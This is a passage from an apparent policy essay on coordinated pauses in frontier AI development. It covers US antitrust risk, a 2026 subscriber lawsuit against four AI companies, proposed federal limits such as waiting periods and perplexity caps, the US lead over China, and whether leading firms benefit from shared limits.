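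Joint pausing should also make companies more honest about test results. The pressure Karnofsky described is strongest when a bad finding stops one company while its rivals carry on. If the finding stops every company, the one that reports it loses much less. Some pressure would remain, because every company would still lose time and revenue, and a company that was behind would lose its chance to catch up.

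### When a joint pause becomes illegal

Companies worried about the legal risk well before the 2026 pauses. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside frontier developers that working with competitors on safety could draw antitrust scrutiny, and quotes Anthropic's request that regulators explain what they would allow.

The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. It applies only when there is an agreement, so a developer's unilateral decision to pause raises little concern. The developer can say publicly why it stopped, and a rival can independently decide to stop too.

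Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without examining the reasons for them. An agreement to limit output is a classic example. A mutual pause looks much like one, because the companies promise each other not to develop or sell certain products for a time.

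A good motive might not save an agreement to pause, even under the more lenient test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevented a catastrophe, because most of the people at risk are outside the market, but no company can count on that in advance.

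The auditor version falls between a solo decision and a mutual agreement. Each developer signs its own contract with the auditor and promises its rivals nothing directly, so Felstead considers it more defensible. But a failed test at one company still stops work at another, and a court could focus on that result rather than on the separate contracts. The arrangement would be legally safer if the auditor set its standards independently and didn't pass commercial plans between companies.

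A joint pause is most credible when the companies make firm promises, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating. These features are also the best evidence of an agreement under competition law. Lawyers may therefore advise looser arrangements, which are easier to defend in court but also easier to abandon. A legal duty to pause largely avoids this problem, because a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with its competitors.

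Antitrust damages for a short joint pause don't look ruinous. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and the pause makes their subscriptions worth 10 percent less for six weeks. They lose about $30 million and could recover $90 million, because successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover triple damages. For a year-long pause, the total would be $720 million. Claims from business customers could add much more. The prospect of years of litigation may deter companies more than these sums, since state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government has no objection.

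Regulators could reduce the uncertainty without a new law. Felstead argued in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (March 2026) that policymakers already have the tools. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened an inquiry into their guidance on how competitors may work together. In new guidelines, the agencies could state when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason, though private plaintiffs could still sue.

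### The lawsuit over the calls to slow down

Subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in northern California on September 18, 2026. The four named plaintiffs, who are in Florida and California according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

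Much of the plaintiffs' case concerns September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and the heads of the other three companies publicly said they agreed with him (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the employees' letter from the summer. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

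The plaintiffs will have to show that the public statements amounted to an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behavior by competitors isn't enough, because each may have acted independently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, which suggests he didn't think the companies could just agree among themselves. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work on giving others confidence in its safety, although that isn't a promise to slow down.

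The companies' later actions don't look much like a common plan either. OpenAI stopped in September because of an incident, and Anthropic delayed a run in November. Constantin noted that the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited AI that improves itself for Gemini's recent leap. But a court could find that an agreement existed even if some companies didn't keep it.

The case appears to be at an early stage, with apparently no reports of a ruling by early December. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation if company lawyers advise executives not to discuss a pause with rivals. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Republican Senator Josh Hawley had said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

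### Common limits proposed in late 2026

Amodei's November essay outlined a federal law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators. The fourth part is the 60-to-90-day wait before developers may use a much more capable model to help improve its successors. A qualified agency could extend that wait.

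The fifth part would control the pace of development. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, but prefers to block models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their capabilities, because this rewards companies for building safer technology. Amodei suggested that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when to require a pause. He would also let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes.

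A computing limit slows everyone, so a developer that obeys it loses little to rivals under the same law. A safeguard rule stops only the companies that aren't ready, so a paused developer can still lose its lead, but only to a rival that passed the test. This gives companies a better incentive to prepare their safeguards, but someone has to judge whether those safeguards are adequate. Lifland prefers computing limits and thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputes over those judgments. Counting chips is easier than judging a safety argument, but limiting chips doesn't make the permitted work safer.

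OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

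perplexity = e^(average loss)

Here the loss is the model's average prediction error per token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers might agree, for example, not to train a model below a perplexity of 4 until they had shown that their safeguards were ready for it.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that using it would push developers toward more RL. RL can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous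 model. These are strong objections to using perplexity alone. A limit could combine perplexity with tests of particular dangerous skills, though those tests have also been hard to interpret.

An agreement among the companies to adopt such limits would be the form of coordinated pausing with the greatest antitrust risk. A law would be safer for them, but its prospects are uncertain. In September, the House Democratic leader said AI regulation would be a priority if his party won a majority, which it did in November. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September, and most Republicans took a similar position.

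### A lead too short for a long slowdown

A US law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. In his plan, if China insisted on racing, US companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

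Amodei's own figures show the difficulty. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He also puts the US lead at 6 to 12 months. To keep any lead, the United States would need China to slow down as well:

minimum slowdown needed in China = slowdown in the United States − US lead

If the United States had a nine-month lead and slowed down by 18 months, China would also have to be delayed by at least nine months for the United States to avoid falling behind. Amodei hopes to restrain Chinese developers by limiting their access to advanced chips, and he supports three bills that Mowshowitz lists, including the AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Those measures might be enough if they worked very well. Otherwise the United States would need China's agreement, and so far the two countries have taken only small steps,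 such as setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

The delay from the waiting period alone would fit within the US lead but fall well short of a year. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm Lifland's result.

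Competition with China is a much weaker reason to refuse a short pause. A six-week pause would use up 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead, even if the developer stopped completely and made up none of the time.

### Who gains from a shared limit

Critics suspect that the leading companies want to protect their position. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' wish for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the calls for a slowdown may be sincere but thinks it would also help the frontier developers strategically.

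How much a limit protects the leading companies depends on its design. If every company must stop where it is, the leader keeps its lead for as long as the halt lasts. If the limit is a ceiling on capability, only the leaders have reached it, so the others can catch up. The safeguard rule that Amodei prefers could also hurt Anthropic if a rival had better protections. Limits proposed by a leading company should therefore be examined in detail, but they wouldn't necessarily favor that company.

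Compliance costs are more likely to help the large companies. If testing, evaluators and extra security cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1 percent of revenue for a company the size of Anthropic, but 5 percent for one with revenue of $1 billion. A company that doesn't yet sell anything might have to give up. Alaga and Schuett would apply their scheme only to frontier models, which would spare smaller developers this cost until their models came close to the best.
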